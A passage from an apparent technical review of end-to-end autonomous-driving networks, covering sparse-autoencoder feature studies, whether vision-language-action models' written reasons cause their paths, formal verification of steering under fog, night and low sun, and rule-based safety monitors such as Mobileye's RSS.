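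### Splitting a planner's activity into features

Studying single units is less helpful in a large network, where one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has units by using a different combination of units for each feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these combinations. It rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum:

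internal activity ≈ strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

Training makes the two sides match as closely as possible while allowing only a few strengths to be above zero at once. Nobody specifies in advance what the patterns should mean, so people name each feature after training, usually by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest.

Gagvani and colleagues applied this method to SMTS, their single-camera planner, which scores 50 candidate paths. SMTS's final query combines the image, the route and the car's past motion. The autoencoder rewrote this query using 384 features, at most 24 of them active in any scene.

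The team grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes, without using labels for the intended route (straight, left or right). This produced four clusters: slow or stopped on a straight route, fast on a straight route, slow left turns and slow right turns. The team then assigned each of 106,360 scenes to its strongest cluster, and the cluster matched the intended route in 98.3% of cases.

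That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the route is one of SMTS's inputs, so the features only had to preserve three numbers that the engineers had supplied. Roughly 80% to 90% of the scenes must also have been straight, because the clusters were right for 99.8% of straight scenes, 92.9% of left turns and 86.4% of right turns, and these rates average 98.3% only with that mix. Always answering "straight" would therefore have been right 80% to 90% of the time. The split between slow and fast driving is also less impressive than it sounds, because SMTS receives the car's recent speed as an input.

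To measure how much the features depend on the camera, the team ran 9,000 images through SMTS. They combined each image with all three routes and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car cruising at about 6 metres per second. They then calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each source.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
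| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image, directly | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The image was therefore involved in about a third of the variation. SMTS does not rely only on the past-motion shortcut that inflates open-loop scores. But these percentages do not measure how much each input controls the driving, because they describe the features rather than the chosen path and depend on the cases the team compared. Comparing two similar speeds, for example, would have made past motion look less important than comparing a stopped car with a moving one did.

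### Editing pictures and turning features up

The team also used an image-editing model to alter 615 recorded scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, while keeping the route and past motion fixed. In one scene, changing the light to red shifted a small set of features and changed SMTS's path from driving on to a full stop. In another, an added stop sign shortened the path. Some edits failed, including one that placed a stop sign oddly and deleted parked cars. In another scene, a clearly visible new stop sign hardly affected the path.

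A feature that becomes stronger at a red light may not cause the car to brake. To test this, the researchers turned up one feature at a time and recalculated the paths. Turning up feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. Turning up feature 326 shifted the end of the path sideways almost as consistently. The researchers did not turn features down, so it is unclear whether removing feature 137 would make SMTS brake less.

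They then compared the two kinds of test. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become stronger when a red light, stop sign or pedestrian appears, and turning it up should increase braking. The two tests agreed in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. The correlation was 0.17, so a feature's response to the edited picture accounted for only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking.

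Ordinary recordings were also an unreliable guide to what a feature does. For curvature, the correlation between a feature and the planner's output predicted the direction of the feature's effect only 40% of the time. An engineer who named features only from the scenes in which they were active would often be wrong about what they did. All of these tests were open-loop, so they don't show how changing a feature would affect a whole drive.

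### Suppressing suspicious features

Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to look for faults in GTRS, a planner that gives each candidate path separate ratings for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, making progress and meeting several other criteria. They replaced one feature at a time with its average value and measured how much each rating changed.

Several features were active when a car was ahead. For paths that would hit that car, these features strongly affected the collision ratings, as they should. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light rating, probably because a close car in front often means that traffic is waiting at a junction. The planner seems to have learned to rely on this correlation in addition to, or partly in place of, the light itself. This is another case of causal confusion, and it could matter at a red light with no queue.

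Feature 177 had lowered several ratings at once, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. For the paper's best-known result, Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and tested the planner on NAVSIM, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Measure | With autoencoder | After suppressing three features |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
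| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited version also beat the original planner, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. It did so by driving more cautiously, and made less progress as a result. The repair is useful and needed no retraining, but it is only weak evidence that the researchers understood the fault. They did not say what the three features represent or compare the result with suppressing three features at random. The score also depends on the autoencoder used. Other versions of the same type scored from 0.418 to 0.552 with nothing suppressed.

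A simpler test on another planner, iPad, gave a clearer result. Removing the rear camera's image did not change the planner's features at all, so the planner had learned not to use that camera. An engineer could act on this finding without working out what any feature represents.

### Does the written reason cause the action?

Vision-language-action models write down a reason before they output a path, which appears to make their steering easier to explain, but the written reason may not be the real one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at the action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce the text and the path from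 the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text.

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They might change "nudge left due to the stopped truck" to "nudge right", for example, and measure the average distance between the old path and the new one. Any rewording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

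effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

They also blanked the cameras to show how far the path moves when the model has no camera view of the road. The table gives these distances in metres. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, given in the model's own text.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path matched stated side |
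|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 | 0.67 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |
| Orion | −0.02 | 0.18 | 2.41 | Too few cases |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, including in 187 of 202 cases on a second set of scenes. Yet deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as rewriting the decision did. The text and the path most likely agree because the same images and driving instruction shape both. The text can therefore describe the manoeuvre well but may not show what caused it.

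Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Rewriting its written decision moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. But its stated direction matched the path less than half the time, and deleting the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. False text could evidently change the model's path, although the model hardly needed its own text to plan one. The poor match may be partly due to the measure, which used only the side on which the path ended. A car can move slightly right within its lane on a left-hand bend and still finish to the left.

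Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the models base their descriptions on the images. But the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

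In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models in the CARLA simulator. They took a text that Orion had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, by 0.85 metres. Orion's text therefore affects its driving, but not through what the words mean. Yet Orion's text matched its actions more often than the Alpamayo models' text matched theirs, so agreement between text and actions was a poor sign of faithfulness.

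The meaning of the text did matter for Alpamayo-1.5. On an empty road, text describing a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than normal. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because Alpamayo had not trained on CARLA's images and may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road. Their result is compatible with that of Manalu and colleagues, because text about a hazard can make the model slow down even though its text about left and right is a poor predictor of where the car will go.

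A model that drives better does not necessarily give better reasons for its driving. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo's output on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, its paths were often closer to the human driver's even when its written reasoning was unchanged or worse. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models what was affecting the car in a scene and what would happen if that changed, for example if a light turned red. The models that answered best were not the ones that adjusted their paths most accurately.

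Training can make the text match the driving more closely. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, a model that checks whether the text fits the scene, whether each step follows from the last and whether the path carries out the decision. After training with this critic, their planner responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare altered scenes as an existing model did. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking for mismatches while the car is driving. Although a mismatch is a good reason for suspicion, finding none is only weak evidence that the text gives the real reason, because a model can calculate its path some other way and still write a reason that fits it.

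### Must good driving be hard to explain?

Bojarski and colleagues concluded in 2020 that high performance inevitably means losing fine-grained explainability. They reasoned that a large network's complexity comes from the task itself.

So far, nobody has fully explained why a large driving network chose a particular path, and to that extent the NVIDIA group's prediction has held up. The autoencoder studies name some features, leave many unnamed, and often find that a feature's apparent meaning does not match its effect.

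Their word "inevitably" is too strong, because examining a network need not make it drive worse. Gagvani and colleagues studied SMTS's features without changing how it plans, and GTRS scored slightly higher with one of the autoencoders inserted into it. Researchers can also answer narrow causal questions without a full account of how the network works, as the NVIDIA group did when they shifted parts of an image and as Motzkus and Bernhard did with the rear camera.

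### What an explanation would have to deliver

To explain a single crash, investigators would need the recorded inputs, the exact software version and a replay that reproduces what the car did. They could then make one change at a time, such as removing glare from the camera images, and check whether the car's path changed. If the car hit a vehicle ahead, a useful explanation would show whether the network failed to detect that vehicle or detected it and still planned a path into it, because the two faults need different repairs. A written explanation from the car's own model would be weak evidence unless earlier tests had shown that the model's text controlled the car's path.

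Engineers looking for a bug can accept a rougher explanation if it leads to a repair that works on new scenes. PilotNet's predicted path once jittered from frame to frame. The team traced the problem to mislabelled training images without having to decode the network's features. The path became steadier after they removed those images, which was good evidence that the bad labels had caused the jitter.

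An approval authority has to judge how a car will drive in the future, so knowing why it braked for one pedestrian is of limited use. The authority would need to know whether the car reliably brakes for pedestrians in the road across the whole operational design domain, how often it misses one, and how often it brakes needlessly. The studies of features and written reasons cover a limited set of recorded or simulated scenes, and most did not let the network drive. They can reveal that a network relies on a bad cue, but they cannot rule this out for untested images.

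## Can a network's steering be proved safe?

A test shows what a network does with one image at a time. Formal verification computes a guarantee that holds for every input in a mathematically described set, including images that no camera has recorded. For a steering network, the guarantee would have this form:

for every image x in the set, | steering for x − reference steering | ≤ limit

The reference might be the network's own steering in clear weather, and the limit might be the largest steering error that still keeps the car in its lane. Engineers have to choose the set, the reference and the limit, and if they choose the set badly, they can learn little about driving from even a correct proof.

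### Bounding a network by hand

A set such as "this road in fog of any strength" contains infinitely many images. Bound propagation covers them all in one calculation by passing ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers.

Take a made-up network with two inputs, the brightness of a left pixel (a) and a right pixel (b). Each can be anything from 0 to 1. The network has two ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

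h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose any output up to 1.5 is safe. The difference a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. Adding the two ranges gives an output range of 0 to 2, and its upper end exceeds the limit.

In fact the output never exceeds 1. The first unit reaches 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and then the second unit is at 0. The calculation treated the units separately, so it allowed for both being large at once. Its bound of 0 to 2 is sound, because no inputs give an output outside that range, but it is loose. The network is safe for the whole set if a sound bound is within the limit, but if the bound exceeds the limit, either the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose to prove it safe.

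A method called CROWN gets tighter bounds by keeping track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1) / 2, so

h₁ ≤ (a − b + 1) / 2

h₂ ≤ (b − a + 1) / 2

When we add these, a and b cancel and the output is at most 1. The network is now proved safe.

The lines still leave gaps. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. In a deep network, such gaps widen the ranges that later layers receive. Cutting the input range into pieces shrinks the gaps. If z runs only from −0.5 to 0.5, the largest gap falls to 0.25, and if z runs from 0 to 1 there is no gap, because the ReLU is a straight line there. The verifier bounds each piece separately and reports the worst result.

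An exact answer may require checking every combination of units being on or off. Each added unit can double the number of combinations, so two units have up to four and 5,000 units have up to 2 to the power 5,000. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

### Why small pixel changes do not describe fog

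Most verification research uses a set of images that is easy to define. It contains every image in which each pixel value differs by at most a small amount, ε, from its value in a recorded image. Each pixel can change independently of its neighbours.

Proofs over such sets are hard to obtain even when ε is tiny. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes a test of two driving networks on dashcam images, one that detects objects and one that selects actions. The verifier checked whether their outputs would still satisfy a set of safety and common-sense rules. It confirmed this for 96.82% of cases with ε at 0.00001, 6.21% at 0.0005, and none at 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

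Fog changes pixels far more than that. It might brighten a patch of dark road from 0.2 to 0.6, which would need an ε of 0.4. But a set that wide also contains images with random speckles, missing lane markings or false ones. No camera would record most of these in fog, and a good network should steer differently if the lane has moved, so a bound over the whole set would be useless.

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds layers in front of the network that turn a few numbers, such as the amount of a lighting change, into an altered image. A standard verifier can then bound those few numbers instead of thousands of pixels. *DeepCert* (2021) also uses a standard verifier to check changes meaningful to people.

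### One dial for fog, night and low sun

In September 2026 Ghalan and colleagues applied this idea to end-to-end steering. They used the CARLA simulator to render the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two images:

blended image = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

The number s sets how strong the effect is, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for full strength. If a pixel is 0.2 in the clear image and 0.6 in fog, it is 0.4 at s = 0.5. The smallest networks in the study took images of 84 × 28 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, but the verifier had only one unknown to bound, s.

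The researchers first tried a standard formula for fog, which produced realistic pictures, but the network reacted to them much more strongly than to CARLA's own fog. Real photographs would not work either, because a clear picture and a foggy one taken on separate drives also differ in viewpoint and traffic. They left out rain because CARLA draws it partly at random.

The study used two roads, a highway loop and an urban main road with tighter corners. For each road, the team trained a large DAVE-2-type network using DAgger, then trained two small networks to copy it. One learned only from clear conditions and the other from all four.

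| Road | Training conditions | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 |
| Highway | Clear, fog, night, low sun | 15,456 |
| Arterial | Clear only | 50,944 |
| Arterial | Clear, fog, night, low sun | 101,888 |

Each small network has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. To add capacity, the team made the networks wider rather than deeper, because extra depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide for the same number of units.

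### How much steering error is too much?

To set the limit, Ghalan and colleagues worked out how far a steady steering error moves the car sideways. Let e be the error in the angle of the front wheels, in radians, v the speed and L the wheelbase. The bicycle model gives, for small angles:

1. The car turns away from its lane at a rate of v × e / L.
2. After t seconds it points in the wrong direction by v × e × t / L.
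3. Its sideways speed is v times that angle, or v² × e × t / L.
4. Adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives the drift, y:

y = v² T² e / 2L

The simulated lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side. The car travels at 20 mph, or 8.94 metres per second, and has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres. T, the time an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane, is 1.85 seconds. The largest acceptable error is then

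e = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) = 0.0147 radians, or about 0.84 degrees

The networks express steering as a fraction of a 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed, so if everything else stayed the same, it would be 0.21 degrees at 40 mph and 0.07 degrees at 70 mph. T might change with speed, but a proof for 20 mph does not apply to motorway driving.

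The verifier examined one position for every 1.6 seconds of driving, or 133 positions on the arterial. At each position, it divided the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded how far the network's steering could move from its value on the clear image. With only four pieces, one result reached 1.07 times the tolerance solely because the bounds were loose. The verifier then averaged the deviations along the route, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. It certified a network for a condition if the average stayed within 0.0120 even with the worst value of s chosen separately at each position. Certification is a mathematical result and does not mean that a car is approved for road use.

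Testing every combination of ten strengths at 133 positions would take 10^133 drives, while computing the bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

### What the proofs predicted

The team also had each network drive three laps in each condition at full strength. The table shows the greatest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. A distance above 67 centimetres means the car left its lane. The table omits the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

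| Road | Training | Condition | Greatest distance | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Fog | 40 cm | Certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Highway | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Highway | All four | Fog | 11 cm | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Night | 26 cm | Certified |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | 16 cm | Certified |
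| Arterial | Clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Night | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | Clear only | Low sun | Left the lane | Not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Fog | 59 cm | Not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Night | 30 cm | Not certified |
| Arterial | All four | Low sun | 67 cm | Certified |

On the highway, the verification results matched the driving results in every case, including the surprising finding that a network trained only in clear conditions could cope with fog.

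On the arterial, the clear-trained network's average steering error peaked at intermediate levels of fog and low sun, which is the result the study's title refers to. The error reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog with s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun with s = 0.60. At full strength, it was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so checking only full-strength images would have cleared the network in both conditions.

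The network trained on all four conditions drove the arterial cleanly in fog and at night, but the method could not certify it for either. The team found actual sequences of strengths, varying from one position to the next, that pushed the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so the failure to certify was not due to looseness in the method. No single strength applied to the whole road pushed the error past the tolerance, and CARLA's fog is uniform along the road. Real fog can be patchy, so it is reasonable to test varying strengths, but fog is unlikely to change every 14 metres in exactly the worst way.

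### How much do these proofs establish?

The car stayed in its lane in all five certified cases, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The method's reasons for refusing to certify the others are less convincing than its verdicts. The laps used each condition at full strength, so an error that peaks at s = 0.41 cannot explain why the car left its lane at s = 1, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. The error at full strength was also within the tolerance for the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway, where only a varying sequence of strengths broke the limit. In three of the five cases where the car left its lane, the method therefore gave the right verdict but underestimated the danger of the condition the car was in. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the networks at the intermediate strengths.

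Averaging may partly explain this. Suppose the steering on the arterial is wrong by 0.2, almost 17 times the tolerance, at five positions in a row, and perfect at the other 128. The steering would be wrong for about eight seconds, but the average error would be only 5 × 0.2 / 133 = 0.0075, so the network would still receive a certificate. The team first tried judging each network by its single worst image, but this rejected networks that drove well. The proof therefore covers only the average error at a fixed list of positions. Concluding from this that the car stays in its lane depends on the drift formula and on a comparison with a few dozen laps.

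The researchers also fitted T to the highway laps, choosing it from the error at which cars began to leave the lane, so some of the agreement on the highway comes from the fitting. They report that changing T by a factor of 1.7 would not alter the highway verdicts. The arterial is the fairer test because they used the same value of T there. But one arterial finding would change if T were only 1% shorter, because the tolerance would rise by 2% and the peak error in intermediate fog would no longer exceed it.

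A blended image also differs from thinner fog. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Suppose full fog leaves a lane marking 20 metres away with 50% of its contrast and one 100 metres away with 3%. Under the standard fog formula, fog of half the density would leave them with 71% and 18%. A half-and-half blend of the clear and foggy images leaves them with 75% and 52%, so the distant marking is much too clear. Blending midday with night gives an even odder image. CARLA turns the headlights on when the sun is below the horizon, so the blend shows faint headlights and a dimmed midday sun together.

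A new set of weights also needs a new proof. The team trained sixteen more networks for the arterial on all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test. A maker would have to repeat the verification after each software update, but at a few minutes per condition, that would be practical for networks this small.

### How far has verification scaled?

The largest of the four networks has nearly as many ReLU units as DAVE-2, NVIDIA's 2016 design, so size alone would probably not rule out a similar calculation for DAVE-2, although its extra layers would loosen the bounds. Current driving systems are much larger and often use transformers.

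Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest in which tools try to prove or refute the same statements about neural networks. The best tools have converged on running bound propagation on graphics processors and splitting the problem into pieces. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the statements about it concerned how it labels images after pixels are changed, in some cases only one pixel. One set of tests used vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters and required the tools to cover brightness changes of one part in 255. Another test moved the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

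In the main scoring, three of the seven tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof with almost no margin might therefore not hold on the chip in the car.

These statements all concern a single pass through a network, but a closed-loop proof has to follow the car over time. The verifier starts with a range of positions and speeds, bounds the network's possible commands, calculates everywhere the car could be a moment later, and repeats. Any overestimate in these ranges carries over into the next step. In the 2026 competition described by Sasaki and colleagues, a tool called CORA took about three seconds to prove that a car with adaptive cruise control would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the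 car ahead began to brake. On a spacecraft-docking problem, CORA's range of possible positions grew too large to be useful, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

That cruise controller had five layers of 20 units and received five numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead. None of the competition's 12 problems used camera images. To trace the motion of a camera-driven car, a verifier must account for what the camera would record from every position, and no exact formula for that exists. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) reports that few studies handle camera images directly, and lists substitutes used in research on lane tracking and runway landing, such as simplified networks and models of how an image forms.

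In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replace the camera with a small image-generating network. Their test car must brake for a stationary obstacle using 32 × 32 pixel images. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 small ranges, or cells. For a greyscale version with an existing image generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The full calculation took 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time.

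Akinwande and colleagues built their own generator for colour images and settled more than 80% of the cells in 550 hours. They expect the whole problem to take about 3,600 hours. This version estimated distance with a convolutional network, whereas the original network used attention, the main mechanism in transformers. In about ten hours of computing, they could prove 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 10 with the full-sized attention network, which was more than twice as accurate at judging distance. They caution that the guarantees apply to the generated images, which have no formal link to images from a real camera.

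Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee so that their methods scale. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that samples the car's starting positions at random but covers every variation its image generator can produce from each one. The researchers tried it on lane following in simulation and with a physical vehicle. If 3,000 random starts all pass, the rule of three used for mileage puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the car's real starting positions resemble the sample. Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues (2025) give probabilistic guarantees for end-to-end driving networks, but only for image changes too small for people to notice.

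### Writing "drive safely" as a formula

Deciding what to prove is also difficult, and faster computers would not change that. A useful rule might be "for every image with a pedestrian in the car's path, the car brakes". To verify it, engineers would need a mathematical description of all such images, which would amount to a perfect pedestrian detector. The description would have to cover pedestrians in any clothing, posture and light, including those half hidden behind a van.

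*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) addresses this problem for an Audi network that outputs the next point the car should drive to. The method attaches a component near the network's output and trains it to recognise when a condition holds, such as the road bending. The verifier can then work with the numbers inside the network instead of the pixels. But the proof depends on this learned component, which may misjudge some images.

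The right action also depends on more than the image. Crossing a solid line is usually wrong, but it may be the best way past a broken-down lorry if nothing is coming. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, good driving includes making progress, obeying traffic rules, keeping passengers comfortable and recovering from mistakes. These aims can conflict, and a formula would have to specify in advance how to resolve every such conflict.

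Ghalan and colleagues avoided most of this by asking only that steering in fog stay close to the same network's steering in clear weather. This needs no definition of good driving, but like DeepRoad's test it would pass a network that always steered straight ahead, so the team had to check separately that each network could drive. The comparison also works only where the right action is the same in both conditions, which is roughly true of steering along a lane at a fixed 20 mph but not of speed, because a careful driver slows down in fog. If a network also controlled the brakes, the same test would penalise it for slowing down and certify it if it kept to its clear-weather speed.

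## Should the network drive alone or behind separate safety checks?

If nobody can prove in advance that a network will drive safely, engineers can still check each of its decisions before the car acts on it. A second program, called a monitor or guard, does this in a short cycle:

1. The network proposes a command or a path.
2. The monitor tests the proposal against explicit rules, using the positions and speeds of whatever is near the car.
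3. If the proposal breaks no rule, the car carries it out.
4. If it breaks one, the system substitutes a safer command, switches to a backup path or brakes.

Monitoring the network is much easier than formally verifying it, because the monitor checks one proposal in one situation instead of every possible image of a pedestrian. But the monitor still needs another program to locate the pedestrian.

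### Who wants the checks?

Waymo told Reuters in 2026 that end-to-end models are not enough to guarantee safety at scale. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety requirements at the scale it operates at. The article gives no figures. Axios also pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start.

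Wayve's engineers think hand-written safety logic can make a car less safe. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, said in the Reuters story carried by TimesLIVE that rules are hard to write for very unusual situations, and that the logic "becomes brittle" in them. But Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data would not make hallucinations go away, and that the design itself had to be safe. So Wayve and Waymo both think a car needs safeguards, and disagree mainly about hand-written rules.

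In 2020, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA, who developed PilotNet, recommended a mixed design. They expected a network like theirs to improve safety as one component among diverse, redundant systems with additional sensors and maps. NVIDIA's commercial software now follows that pattern. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end system does the core driving in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA while a conventional safety system runs in parallel.

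General Motors argues that rules placed around an end-to-end network improve safety but are not enough, because the network remains hard to inspect and validate (Agarwal, 2026, *Compound AI*). GM therefore also has the network output readable objects and maps, which engineers can test separately.

### Does end-to-end training need too much data?

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, has made the most detailed case against pure end-to-end driving. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, now Mobileye's technology chief and chief executive, argued that such a system could need exponentially more examples than one with meaningful intermediate steps.

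They began with testing. If a system may fail only once in a billion cases, engineers need on the order of a billion examples just to tell whether it is good enough. But a crash usually requires several things to go wrong together. For example, a car may hit another vehicle because its detector missed the vehicle and the vehicle was in a dangerous position. If vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others, then

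chance of both ≤ chance of a miss × chance of a dangerous position

Suppose two independent failures each have a chance of one in 1,000. Engineers can confirm each figure with a few thousand examples, even though the chance of both failures happening together is one in a million. A separate radar detector would lower the combined chance further. In the paper's example, three events each have a chance of one in a million, and a factor of 1.1 per event allows for slight dependence. The chance of all three happening together is about 1.3 in a billion billion.

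The argument has three weak points. Its mathematics covers only the testing of a finished system, and the claim that training needs even more data is only an expectation. It also assumes that camera and radar failures are nearly independent, which takes a lot of data to check. To confirm that the radar misses at most one in 1,000 of the vehicles the camera misses, engineers would need about 3,000 camera misses. At one miss per million examples, collecting them would take three billion examples.

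The calculation's third weakness is that it leaves out crashes in which every module worked correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assumed these were very rare, and gave a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But information can be lost between modules even when each one works correctly, which is why the NVIDIA group avoided separate modules.

Since 2016, end-to-end systems have learned to handle much everyday driving, so they did not need a prohibitive amount of data. The concern about testing has proved more accurate, because developers must still test over enormous distances to show that fatal errors are rare enough.

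Newer theory is mixed on whether training on intermediate steps takes fewer examples than training on final answers alone. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies programs that apply one learned rule over and over. If the training data shows every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps. If it shows only the final answer, the number of examples grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks where learning the final answer takes no examples but learning the single step takes many. Driving does not repeat one simple rule, so these results show only that training on final answers does not always take exponentially more examples.

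In their 2024 talk, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz added other arguments. They consider a camera, a radar and a lidar that each fail independently once in 1,000 cases. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the vote is wrong about three times in a million. A single network trained on all three first learns to use the two easier sensors, which brings its error down to about one in 1,000. It then learns the harder camera signal only from the rare cases where those two disagree, so it makes almost no progress for a long time. They proved this for a toy problem with five yes-or-no inputs, not for a driving network.

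Another problem in the talk is one that more data would not solve. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping, so a network trained to copy them learns to do the same. An explicit rule can require a full stop even if full stops are rare in the recordings. Reinforcement learning could also penalise rolling stops, but engineers would then have to write the rule into the training.

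### A safe-distance rule with numbers

The most developed set of driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), also from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accepted that no car can avoid every crash, since a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot stop others from hitting it. Their aim was a car that never causes one. RSS has five principles:

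- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another.

Each principle becomes a formula. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond and may accelerate at a rate of up to *a* in that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

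Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8:

gap = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

If the gap falls below 40.4 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-assisted proof that cars following the RSS rules for speed and distance do not collide.

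The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions about braking. If the rear car will reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap drops to 22 metres. If the front car might stop dead, as if it had hit a wall, the gap rises to 65 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to set these assumptions.

The proof also assumes that the measured distance is correct. If the car's sensors measure 45 metres to the vehicle ahead when the actual distance is 35, the rule allows the car to continue even though it is already more than five metres too close.

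### Two checks tested on driving networks

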